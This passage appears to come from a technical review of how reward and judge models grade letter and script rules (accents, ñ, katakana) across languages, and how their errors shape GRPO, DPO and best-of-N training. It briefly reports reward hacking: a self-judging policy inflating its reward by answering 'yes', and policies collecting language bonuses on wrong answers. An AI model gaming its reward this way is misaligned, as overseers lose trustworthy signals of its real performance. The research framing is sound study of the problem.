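|---|---|---|---|---|
| años | 4 | 5 | años | a, C3, B1, os |
| ሰላም | 3 | 9 | ሰላም | E1, 88, B0, E1, 88, 8B, E1, 88, 9D |

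If "años" is one token, the network receives it as a single number that doesn't indicate that the word contains ñ. The network can learn the spelling only indirectly, for example from texts that spell words out. The French word "écrit" and its unaccented spelling "ecrit" may likewise start out as unrelated tokens. If the tokeniser falls back on single bytes, ñ is always the pair C3 and B1, which should be easier to detect.

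If tokens were the whole problem, models would have more trouble with letters in English than in Amharic, because English words are split into fewer tokens. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) tested models on letters and words in eight languages, including English, where the average word has 1.32 tokens, and Amharic, where it has 7.69. In some tasks, a model has to spell a word, decide whether it contains a certain character, or insert, delete, replace or swap characters. In others, it does similar things with the words of a sentence. The prompts are in English, with examples from the language being tested.

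The table shows some results for Llama 3.3 70B. In the "ciphered" version, Edman and colleagues replaced each English letter with an Amharic character. In the "single bytes" version, they kept the English letters but prevented the tokeniser from joining them.

| Task | English | Amharic | English, ciphered | English, single bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out a word | 99.5% | 96.3% | 100.0% | 85.0% |
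| Does the word contain this character? | 75.7% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| Delete a character | 67.5% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 78.8% |
| Insert a character | 13.5% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 20.9% |
| Insert a word | 96.6% | 92.8% | 97.1% | 1.4% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 75.2% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 39.4% |

Asking whether a word contains a character is closest to what a grader has to do. Llama got this wrong for 24% of English words, compared with 50% for guessing, even though it could spell out English words almost perfectly. So the model can produce the letters, but it doesn't reliably use them to answer a yes-or-no question.

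Tokens explain only part of this. Splitting English into single bytes raised accuracy on the same question by seven points, while disguising it as Amharic raised it by 23. Edman and colleagues suspect that a model's knowledge of a language interferes, because the model tends to write real words and grammatical sentences even when the task calls for a string like "thebreb". Single-byte English is an unusual format and made Llama produce strange output on the word tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tokens.

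Results in Arabic and Russian resembled those in English. In Japanese and Chinese, models did better with characters than with words, which is unsurprising because the average word has only about 1.5 characters. Edman and colleagues conclude that models' difficulties outside English are not always with characters, and that in some languages they have none.

Models reportedly score higher in languages in which they are less proficient, but this depends on the model. All five Llama and Gemma models scored highest in Amharic. Qwen 2.5 7B scored lowest in Amharic, at 41.9%, and Qwen 2.5 32B also scored lower in Amharic than in English.

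*EXECUTE*'s main results don't cover French or Spanish, and its Hindi tests treat a letter and its attached marks as one character, so a model never has to look for a mark on its own. The closest test to spotting an accent is in Korean, where letters combine into syllable blocks. The best model was right 96.6% of the time when asked whether a block such as 둘 contains a certain letter, and the worst was right 63.7% of the time. Models can apparently learn to detect part of a character, although Korean letters may be easier to detect than accents.

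### Where the letter count gets lost

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of models to find out why they miscount letters. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models did little better. Most Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same number, typically 1. Instruction-tuned versions reached only about 40% accuracy.

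The researchers then trained probes, which are small linear classifiers, to predict the correct count from the network's internal state. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words they had not seen in training. They could recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, a probe on Qwen 2.5 3B stayed below 80%.

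Datta and colleagues converted the internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next token. In Qwen 2.5 3B, three components in the last two layers shifted probability from the correct count to the model's wrong answer, by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last layer caused almost all of the shift, about 7.5 points.

"Late suppression" in the title refers to this, but the evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence that the count is encoded. The researchers averaged these shifts over about 100 prompts that the model had answered incorrectly, so the wrong answer had to come out ahead somewhere. The result shows where the wrong answer comes out ahead, but not that the network had reached the right answer and then discarded it. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

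The findings are fairly encouraging for scalar reward models. These models don't predict a next token, so a fault in that step need not affect them. The linear layer that produces their score does the same kind of calculation as a probe. If information about a forbidden letter reaches that layer, training could adjust the layer to use it. But Datta and colleagues tested only single English words, and a reward model would have to retain information about one stray ñ over hundreds of tokens.

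### Scarce preference data

Most public preference data is in English. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a platform where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. By January 2024, 77% of the conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language had less than 2%. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports that a later release contains 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, with 126 language labels. In *Search Arena* (2025), which collects votes on models with web search, 56.4% of prompts are in English, 11.4% in Russian and 6.8% in Chinese.

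*HelpSteer3-Preference* contains 40,476 pairs, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of these, French and Spanish for 10.1% each (about 810 pairs per language), Japanese for 7.0% (about 560) and Indonesian for 2.1% (about 170). Annotators tended to see smaller differences between the answers in the multilingual part than in the English parts. Reward model training excludes pairs with an average preference of zero, so the number of usable pairs is smaller.

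Many reward models don't use even this much. *mR3* compares itself with 17 earlier reward and judge models and lists 13 of them as covering a single language. Some gaps are closing. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the French government's comparison platform has collected several hundred thousand French prompts and interactions. French makes up only 1.5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, an older public set of conversations.

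Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that reward models trained on English preference data often grade other languages better than models trained on data in those languages. A lack of preference data in a language may therefore not explain worse grading in it. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained a separate reward model on each version, using two base models with 3 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on translations of RewardBench.

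The reward models trained in English were more accurate than those trained in the language of the test in all four languages, by 3% to 4% on average according to Hong and colleagues. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged here over the two base models.

| Part of the test | Spanish | Italian | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | +4.6 | +6.9 | +1.3 | −12.6 |
| Harder chat | +0.9 | +3.6 | −0.5 | +3.6 |
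| Safety | +2.4 | +1.5 | +4.0 | +2.0 |
| Reasoning | +6.2 | +6.3 | +12.6 | +21.8 |
| Average | +3.5 | +4.6 | +4.3 | +3.7 |

Almost three quarters of the advantage comes from reasoning, which is mostly mathematics and code. Excluding reasoning, the average advantage is about 1.5 points. The English-trained models did much worse in ordinary Chinese chat.

The experiment also doesn't show the effect of data scarcity, because every reward model was trained on the same number of pairs. The non-English models learned from machine translations, and translation may have damaged code and mathematical notation in particular. Untranslated data might work better, as the Chinese preference data behind CHEEMS did. Fu and Liu found that more multilingual training did not guarantee consistent verdicts across languages.

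To explain their result, Hong and colleagues compared each reward model's internal states for the same passage in five languages. Training on English kept these states closest to the base model's, while training on Korean made them most similar across languages. The researchers argue that a reward model should preserve what the base model learned about each language. That would presumably also help with checking letters and scripts, but their test measures only general answer quality.

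### Labels that rarely depend on a letter rule

Even with plenty of data, a reward model learns to penalise a violation only if the labels reflect it. Suppose the score is the sum of an answer's general quality, q, and a bonus w for following a letter rule, with c = 1 for an answer that complies and c = 0 for one that doesn't. Training adjusts the difference between two scores, which is

r(A) − r(B) = q(A) − q(B) + w × (c(A) − c(B)).

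If both answers comply, or both violate the rule, the last term is zero and the pair provides no information about w. Useful pairs are probably rare. Suppose 1% of prompts contain a letter rule, and exactly one of the two answers follows it in half of those cases. *HelpSteer3-Preference* would then contain about 160 useful pairs in English, four in Spanish and three in Japanese. (The 1% and the half are invented, since nobody seems to have published the real figures.)

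Annotators can also push w in the wrong direction, because an answer that avoids katakana may read awkwardly. If annotators chose the violating answer in 60% of the useful pairs, and the reward model detected no other difference in quality, the best-fitting value of w would be ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, and the model would reward violations.

The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* should reduce this risk. Annotators rank answers first by overall helpfulness and then by correctness and completeness, where following instructions has priority. They should mark an answer as "much better" if it follows all instructions and the other doesn't.

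But the guidelines also tell annotators to judge the overall impact of violations instead of counting them, and to ignore small typos unless the answers otherwise look equal. In an ordinary French answer, a missing accent is a small typo. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to give accents little weight, even when a prompt explicitly asks for correct accents.

Annotators' short reasons for their choices suggest what they paid attention to. Words about correctness, such as "incorrect" or "missing", appear in 49.4% of the reasons, and words about length or detail in 31.2%. Words such as "instruction", "helpful" and "useful" appear in 16.5%, and in only 10.5% of the multilingual reasons. These counts are a rough guide at best, because an annotator could call an answer that violated an instruction "incorrect", and the multilingual reasons are shorter.

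There is better evidence that reward models pick up preferences that outweigh an error they could otherwise detect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* tested its reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which some wrong answers differ from the right one by a single word. A reward model trained on the English parts of the paper's data preferred the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer.

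The score of a reward model trained only on the multilingual part fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. That model was trained on about a quarter as many pairs, so the amount of data can't explain its advantage. The errors in RM-Bench concern content and code, not letters, but a reward model could well treat a stray accent in a long, detailed answer the same way.

What annotators look for also affects the result. For programming tasks, they had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their labels scored 94.0% on RM-Bench when the right answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, but only 52.2% when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted.

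Preference labels of this kind can't explain every error judge models make, but these models can also give too little weight to compliance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better on RewardBench 2 prompts when it had a guide to such cases, which suggests this.

### A preference for predictable text

Some graders may also prefer the answer that looks more like typical text. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o favours machine-translated text in lower-resource languages. Judge models chose the machine translation more often when its internal representation was closer to that of English text. They also chose it more often when it was easier to predict from an English translation.

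These are correlations, but a training experiment supports them. The researchers trained a judge model to keep both features separate from the information it uses for its verdicts. Among verdicts that stayed the same when the two texts swapped places, 14.7% favoured the machine version, compared with 42.1% without the training tasks that target these features.

A letter rule often makes an answer less predictable, as when a ban on katakana means writing a loanword in hiragana. Reward models may penalise this, since Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that less probable chat answers often got lower scores within a single language. If so, graders would miss more violations of a ban on ordinary letters or accents. The same preference would help them check an instruction to add missing accents, because the compliant answer is the more typical one. However, Zhang and colleagues compared human-written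 text with machine translations, not texts that differ in a few letters.

### Failure in every language or a gap between languages

If graders miss these violations because they read tokens rather than letters, they should miss them in English too. Differences between languages would then depend on how the tokeniser splits words, and a lower-resource language could even be easier to check. If the cause is the preference labels used in training, graders should also miss violations in every language, because the labels probably depend on a letter rule in few of the training pairs in any language.

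If scarce training data is the cause, the main effect should be a difference between languages, with the fewest misses in English and more in Yoruba than in French. If graders favor predictable text, they should miss violations in every language, but more often in lower-resource ones.

Most of the graders in RewardBench 2 do badly on constraints even in English, which a lack of data in other languages can't explain. For reward models, the labels seem the most likely main cause, because these models can often detect a one-word error when length doesn't favour the wrong answer. Outside English, the shortage of data probably makes the problem worse by leaving even fewer useful pairs, but nobody knows by how much.

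A training experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would train several reward models from the same base model and the same ordinary English preference set, adding a different set of 5,000 preference pairs for each. They would then measure how often each reward model misses violations in Spanish, using pairs of answers that differ only in the violation. The table shows the results each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

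| Added pairs | Letters don't reach the score | Too little Spanish data | Labels ignore letter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Spanish pairs | no change | fewer misses | no change |
| English pairs that differ only in a letter rule | no change | no change | fewer misses, if the lesson transfers |
| Spanish pairs that differ only in a letter rule | no change | fewer misses | fewer misses |

The test should use different letters from the training pairs, so that a reward model can't pass just by learning to give lower scores to text containing ñ. It should also include prompts without any rule, where the letter shouldn't lower the score.

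As an easier first check, researchers could train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from an existing reward model's internal state at the last token whether an answer contains a forbidden letter. If the probe works on new answers but violations don't lower the score, the model represents the violation but training hasn't taught it to use that information. If the probe works in English but fails in Spanish, the problem is probably in how the model processes Spanish text, and better labels alone may not fix it.

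## What happens when such a grader trains or selects a multilingual model?

A grader pushes the policy towards violating a constraint if it scores violations higher, on average, than compliant responses. A grader whose scores are unrelated to compliance mostly adds noise.

### A GRPO example

Suppose a user asks in Japanese for a description of the djembe written without katakana, and the policy writes four answers. Two use katakana for loanwords and read smoothly. The other two avoid it but sound less natural. A reward model gives them the invented scores below. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.7, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, about 0.158.

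| Answer | Katakana | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 0.9 | +0.2 | +1.26 |
| 2 | present | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.63 |
| 3 | none | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.63 |
| 4 | none | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.26 |

Training now makes both violating answers more likely and both compliant answers less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces the katakana in answer 1 along with its smooth phrasing. If a program instead scored compliance as 1 and a violation as 0, answers 1 and 2 would get advantages of −1, and answers 3 and 4 would get +1.

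The reward model may even have detected the katakana. If answers 1 and 2 would otherwise have scored 1.1 and 1.0, it deducted 0.2 from each, but they still score higher than the other answers. A penalty reverses the direction of training only if it is larger than the score advantage from fluency.

Often none of the sampled answers follows the constraint, so training has no compliant answer to reinforce. In M-IFEval, models told to avoid katakana did so in only 14.3% of their answers. If each of four answers had that chance independently, all four would violate the ban in 54% of groups. A program that checks for katakana would then give every answer 0, and GRPO would get no training signal from the prompt. A reward model would still rank the four answers by fluency, and training would continue as if the prompt contained no ban.

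### Scores unrelated to compliance

Now suppose the four answers receive the same four scores in random order. There are six ways to choose the two scores that go to the violating answers, and these give an average advantage of +0.95, +0.32, 0, 0, −0.32 or −0.95. The mean of these six values is zero, so a single update may favour or discourage katakana, but over many prompts the updates have no consistent direction.

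Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the general case for graders that output only 0 or 1. The result depends on Youden's index, J, which here is the share of compliant answers the grader accepts minus the share of violating answers it accepts. On average, a compliant answer's advantage exceeds a violating answer's by

J / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The judge model in the invented table in the first section accepted four of five compliant answers and three of five violating ones, so its J is 0.2. If half of the policy's answers comply, this judge model accepts 70% of all answers, σ is about 0.46, and the difference in advantage is 0.44. A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a σ of 0.5, which gives a difference of 2. The judge model still trains the policy to comply, but with about a fifth of the force.

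In this theory, training with a positive J leads to the same final result as training with a perfect grader, only more slowly. If J is zero, training favors neither compliance nor violations, and if it is negative, violations become dominant. Rad and colleagues used deliberately corrupted rewards to train Qwen 2.5 3B to write Python code, and the direction of training changed at J = 0, as predicted.

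*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty rewards, mostly for mathematics and code. In one study, at a J of 0.3, the Python policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. A missed violation is a false acceptance, the more harmful kind of error in this experiment. In another study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

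Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Reversing the rewards for 40% of maths questions lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's final accuracy only from 75.85% to 72.02%. But in arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a grader that accepted wrong answers containing a trigger, the word "python", reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the policy already produced it. When the trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

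If the same holds for script rules, a reward model that favours katakana is a serious problem, because a Japanese policy already uses katakana in most answers before training starts and so doesn't have to discover the trigger.

### Shifted and bunched scores

A constant difference in scores between languages does not affect GRPO if all the answers to a prompt are in the same language, because GRPO subtracts the average score from each answer's score. Adding eight points to every score, roughly the gap that Zhou, Resck and colleagues found between English and Ukrainian for one answer, also raises the average by eight.

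| Change | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.158 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Add 8 to every score | 8.9, 8.8, 8.6, 8.5 | 8.7 | 0.158 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| Make every gap a tenth as large | 0.72, 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 | 0.7 | 0.0158 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

Leniency in a judge model can cancel out in a similar way. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of compliant and 20% of violating answers in English, and 90% and 40% in Hindi. It misses twice as many violations in Hindi, but J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is 0.5 in both languages, so the push towards compliance is about equally strong.

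The shift does matter if the answers in a group are in different languages. If answer 4 were in a language whose scores run 0.5 points higher, it would score 1.0, the highest of the four. The shift would also matter if the algorithm subtracted the average of a whole multilingual batch.

In the last row of the table, where the scores are bunched, the best and worst answers are only 0.04 apart but get the same advantages as when they were 0.4 apart. This is useful if the small differences are real, but if they are mostly noise, GRPO amplifies the noise as much as it would a real difference.

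Subtracting the average removes only errors that all the answers share. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses the remaining errors, which can give a good answer a negative advantage. Suppose an answer truly deserves 0.1 more than its group's average, and the grader adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of the group's four scores. The answer then scores below average about 12% of the time. If it deserves only 0.05 more, with errors of the same size, this happens about 28% of the time. Scores are closer together in some languages, as in Persian in the 2026 rerun of M-RewardBench. This could make training noisier in those languages, but only if the errors don't shrink as well.

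*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the diversity of answers when the reward was Bradley-Terry style. The division made little difference when the reward was sparse and noise-free. These tests concerned general quality, not constraints.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes an extreme case from recommender systems, where the reward was the share of people who had named a recommended item. If one list matched the choice of a single person out of 40 and the other lists matched nobody's, that one vote counted as much as a unanimous choice would have. One training run without length control diverged after about 850 steps, but another with length control worked, so this is a worst case. Rewards of 0 or 1 don't have this problem, because the standard deviation in a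 group of eight with mixed results is always between 0.33 and 0.5.

A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the difference that changes what these algorithms optimise. Without the division, small gaps between scores lead to small updates, so noise does less harm when scores are close together. But in multilingual training, a language with a narrow spread of scores then has less influence on the policy.

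### Choosing the best of several answers

Given the four djembe answers, best-of-N sampling picks answer 1, which violates the ban. Shifting all the scores by a constant or bunching them together doesn't change this choice, but the closer the scores are, the more easily noise determines which answer is picked.

If a reward model's scores are unrelated to compliance, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers doesn't make a compliant one more likely to be selected. If a policy avoids katakana in 14.3% of its answers, the selected answer will avoid it 14.3% of the time, whether N is 4 or 64. A checker that reliably recognized compliance would find a compliant answer among 16 independent samples about 92% of the time.

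If the grader tends to score violating answers above compliant ones, sampling more answers can make the selected one less likely to comply. Suppose half of the policy's answers comply, but every violating answer outscores every compliant one. The highest-scoring of N answers then complies only if all N do, which happens for about 6% of prompts when N is 4 and almost never when N is 16.

In best-of-N selection, a larger N is a risk when the grader is biased, although developers can reverse the damage by replacing the grader. After reinforcement learning, the bias is in the policy's weights, so replacing the grader alone does not remove it.

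### Soft-RLVR: training on constraints with an imperfect judge model

The most direct evidence on constraints comes from *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), though only in English. The researchers used GRPO to train Cohere's Command R7B on 56,339 prompts containing IFEval's 25 types of checkable constraint. Programs could check every constraint, so the researchers could measure what they lost by using a judge model instead.

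In Soft-RLVR, a language model first turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A judge model then answers each question about each response. The reward is based on the share of questions answered "yes", so a response that meets two of three requirements gets partial credit.

Before training, the policy scored 73.89% on IFEval. After 500 steps with one of OpenAI's open models as the judge, it reached 84.20% (GPT-OSS-20B) or 85.00% (GPT-OSS-120B). With the program's verdicts as the reward, it reached 88.92%. Training with a judge model therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that training with the program did.

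Some of the shortfall comes from the checklists, not from the judge model. The table shows IFEval scores after 200 steps with three kinds of checklist.

| Judge model | Checklist by the untrained policy | Checklist by DeepSeek-R1 | The actual constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.07% | 82.41% | 85.90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.97% | 84.00% | 86.58% |

With the program as the grader, the score reached 87.20% at the same point. When the judge models had an exact list of the constraints, their errors lowered the score by only 1.3 and 0.6 points, and a 0.6-point difference on a test of 541 prompts could easily be chance. A weak judge model did much worse, and the score stayed at 73.83% when a frozen copy of the untrained policy judged the answers using DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

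Dash and colleagues also compared the judge models with the program on answers from the untrained policy. When given the actual constraints one at a time, GPT-OSS-20B accepted 87.3% of those the answer met and 28.3% of those it violated. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B were 86.0% and 28.8%. These judges missed more than a quarter of the violations but still taught the policy to follow constraints, as the theory predicts for a J of nearly 0.6.

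J does not fully predict the quality of the trained policy, however. The larger judge model had a slightly lower J but produced a slightly better policy. When the judge models gave one verdict on the whole answer, J fell to 0.14 for the smaller model and 0.26 for the larger one, yet training on those verdicts raised IFEval to 80.80% and 85.58%, respectively. Dash and colleagues suggest that the judge models also rejected some answers for poor content, which counts as an error against the program's verdict but can still be a useful signal.

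J can also be zero or negative for one type of constraint while the average J is positive. Training would then fail to improve the model on that type, or make it worse, while the overall score rose. A ban on katakana could be such a case in Japanese, but the experiment contains no Japanese prompts and no scalar reward model.

The share of missed violations can also change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge model that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A judge model that starts with a useful J may therefore have a lower one as the policy improves.

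The risk is greatest when the policy judges its own responses. In one experiment, Dash and colleagues used the same weights for writing and judging and updated them together. The policy's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps because the model could raise its reward by answering "yes" more often as the judge. They prevented this by training the model on labelled verdicts and penalising suspicious approvals, which brought the score to 77.02% after 100 steps.

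### CroCo: an English reward model in other languages

*CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) used a reward model trained on English preferences to improve policies in several languages, all written in the Latin script. It tested general quality and ordinary language tasks, not checkable constraints.

The researchers translated about 20,000 English prompts into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Two policies, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model built on a multilingual base, scored the answers. Its accuracy on M-RewardBench averages 88.2% over 23 languages, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest grader in the benchmark's original test.

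For each prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with one about two standard deviations below the average. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a constant shift in a language's scores cancels out if both answers are in that language.

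The shift was small. For EuroLLM's answers, average scores in the seven languages differed by at most about 0.9 points, while the standard deviation within a language was about 6. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found larger shifts, but they used older reward models and included languages with other scripts.

On EuroEval, which tests reading comprehension, knowledge and similar skills, training on all seven languages together changed EuroLLM's scores by between −1.3 and +1.2 points. Six of the seven languages stayed level or improved. Training on one language at a time raised the Italian score by 3.6 points. For aya-3B, the changes were all between −0.5 and +0.6 points. The paper reports gains for this model in 11 of 14 settings, but its detailed results show gains in only seven.

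The improvement was clearer on open-ended questions. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge model, the trained EuroLLM beat the original in 53.8% to 58.4% of comparisons, depending on the language, and the trained aya-3B won 55.5% to 66.3%. With a second judge model, Magistral, the gains were smaller, and the original aya-3B won slightly more often than the trained version in English and Danish. The reward model and the first judge model both come from the Qwen family, so they may share some preferences.

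Zhang and colleagues also tried a form of best-of-N training, in which the policy learned to imitate the highest-scoring of its 64 answers. This lowered aya-3B's EuroEval scores by 3.0 to 10.6 points and had mixed effects on EuroLLM. The choice of answers can't fully explain the drop, because imitating translated reference answers also lowered the scores.

In a small test in Danish, DPO on pairs prepared in advance raised EuroLLM's score by about 0.6 points, while scoring new answers during training left the model within 0.2 points of its starting score. The researchers suspect that continual scoring amplifies the reward model's biases. But they tested continual scoring only in Danish, and with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

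CroCo therefore shows that an English-trained reward model can rank answers well enough to improve a policy's general quality in related languages. But these tests would not have detected whether the French and Spanish policies also got worse at following instructions to leave out accents.

### GRPO Beyond English: rewarding the language of reasoning

*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and logic puzzles. Programs checked the answers, so the experiment involved no reward model, but it shows what reinforcement learning can do in languages other than English when the main reward is reliable.

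The researchers trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts in 11 languages. A correct answer earned 1 point. Only correct answers could earn either of two bonuses, each worth up to half a point. One was for following the required format, and the other was for the language of the reasoning, which is the text a model writes before its final answer. The language bonus rewarded reasoning in English in the "English" setting and reasoning in the language of the prompt in the "native" setting.

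Both bonuses led models to reason in the intended language most of the time. On languages seen in training, models trained on a single language reasoned in English 90.7% of the time with the English bonus, and in the training language 94.9% of the time with the native-language bonus. Accuracy was 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points higher with the English bonus, depending on the model. This gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

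Dobler and colleagues applied the native bonus only if the untrained model already used the language in at least 2.5% of its reasoning, since GRPO can't reinforce behavior the model never produces. The same limit would affect Spanish prompts that require an exact number of ñs, because the models tested in M-IFEval always failed them.

Limiting the language bonus to correct answers also mattered in another experiment. In one training phase in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026), a policy could earn reward for using the target language even if its answer was wrong. Wrong answers received 44% to 82% of all the reward, and nearly all of them were in the target language. A policy can thus earn an easy part of the reward without doing the task, much as the fluent djembe answers score highly while violating the ban.

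The language of the training prompts also mattered. On puzzle types used in training, Swahili accuracy rose by 32.2 points after training on Swahili prompts and by 17.3 after training on English ones. Training in a third language can also transfer better than training in English. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), a model trained on German prompts solved 63.3% of Bengali maths problems, compared with 47.5% after training on English prompts.

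Some models also lost skills. On difficult maths problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy in the training language fell by an average of 15.7 points. Training on English prompts largely avoided such losses. When Dobler and colleagues trained the Qwen3 chat models on Swahili or Telugu, their performance dropped sharply on nine tasks with English content, including counting letters and spelling words backwards. Each configuration was run only once, so some of the individual losses may not recur.

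### Has multilingual RLHF eroded letter and script rules?

No published study seems to have measured whether RLHF in several languages makes a policy worse at following letter or script rules. It plausibly could, since reward models often rank answers that break such rules first in English, and avoiding katakana or accents makes an answer less natural. But the size of the effect is unknown, and there may be none. Few training prompts contain such rules, and the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the policy limits how much training can change it.

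A drop in compliance after training doesn't by itself show that the reward model is at fault, because training in one language can apparently damage some skills without any grading errors. The models in *GRPO Beyond English* got worse at a group of tasks that includes letter puzzles, although a program had checked every answer they trained on.

Researchers could separate the two causes by training two copies of the same policy on the same multilingual prompts, one with the reward model's scores and the other with its scores shuffled among the answers in each group. Shuffling preserves the scores' average and spread but removes any preference for violations. Checkers would measure how often each copy obeys letter and script rules in every language, before and after training. If compliance falls only in the copy trained on unshuffled scores, the reward model's preferences are the likely cause.

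## Can program checks or better graders close the gap?

When a developer knows that a prompt bans katakana, a program can check the answer and add the result to the reward, so the reward model doesn't have to detect the violation. Several research groups have trained policies this way, including one that did it for Arabic letters and diacritics. Their policies follow constraints more often, but some answer the user's question worse.

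### Adding a program's verdict to the score

In the djembe example from the previous section, the reward model preferred the two answers with katakana. If the developer adds 1 to the score of every answer that passes the checker, the average reward becomes 1.2 and the standard deviation about 0.354.

| Answer | Katakana | Score | Bonus | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
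| 1 | present | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.85 | +1.26 |
| 2 | present | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.13 | +0.63 |
| 3 | none | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | +1.13 | −0.63 |
| 4 | none | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.85 | −1.26 |

Training now favours the compliant answers. The reward model still has some influence, so answer 3, the smoother of the two, is reinforced more than answer 4.

The bonus has to be large enough to outweigh the reward model's preference. With a bonus of 0.3, the four rewards would be 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, and training would neither encourage nor discourage katakana. With a bonus above 0.4, every compliant answer outscores every violating one. The bonus needed depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are, which can differ between languages, so a bonus that works in Persian may be too small in English.

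If all four answers contain katakana, the checker adds no reward to any of them, and training still reinforces the most fluent one, even though it breaks the rule. Sampling more answers helps if the policy sometimes complies, as it does when told to avoid katakana. It helps much less when the prompt requires an exact number of ñs, which the models in M-IFEval never got right.

### IF-RLVR: one reward per constraint

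Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained policies on program rewards alone. Their method, IF-RLVR, attaches several checkable constraints to each prompt and adds up the results:

reward = Σᵢ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ,

where vᵢ is the checker's verdict on constraint i, and mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that the developer sets. If the multipliers and weights are all 1, an answer that meets two of three constraints gets 2 points.

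The training constraints were IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. To test whether the policy had learned more than these particular rules, the researchers used IFBench, which has 58 other types. They also tried adding a reward model's score S to the program's reward V:

- V + 1, if V is above 0 and S is above a cut-off
- V − 0.5, if V is above 0 and S is at or below the cut-off
- V, if V is 0 or less

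The table shows the results for Tulu 3 8B. AlpacaEval 2 measures general answer quality with a judge model.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before IF-RLVR | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program reward and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Rewards from program checks greatly improved compliance, even on constraint types the policy had not trained on, but general quality fell by 12 points. In one case, the user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighting. The policy kept repeating the keywords in bold and never worked out the price.

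Adding the reward model restored most of the lost quality, but only about a quarter of the IFBench improvement remained. When a prompt has two constraints, the formula can also score an answer that breaks one above an answer that meets both. Suppose the user asks for at most 100 words and no katakana, and each constraint is worth 1 point. A fluent answer that respects the word limit but uses katakana gets 1 point for the word limit and 1 for fluency, for a total of 2. An awkward answer that meets both constraints gets 2 points but loses 0.5 for awkwardness, for a total of 1.5.

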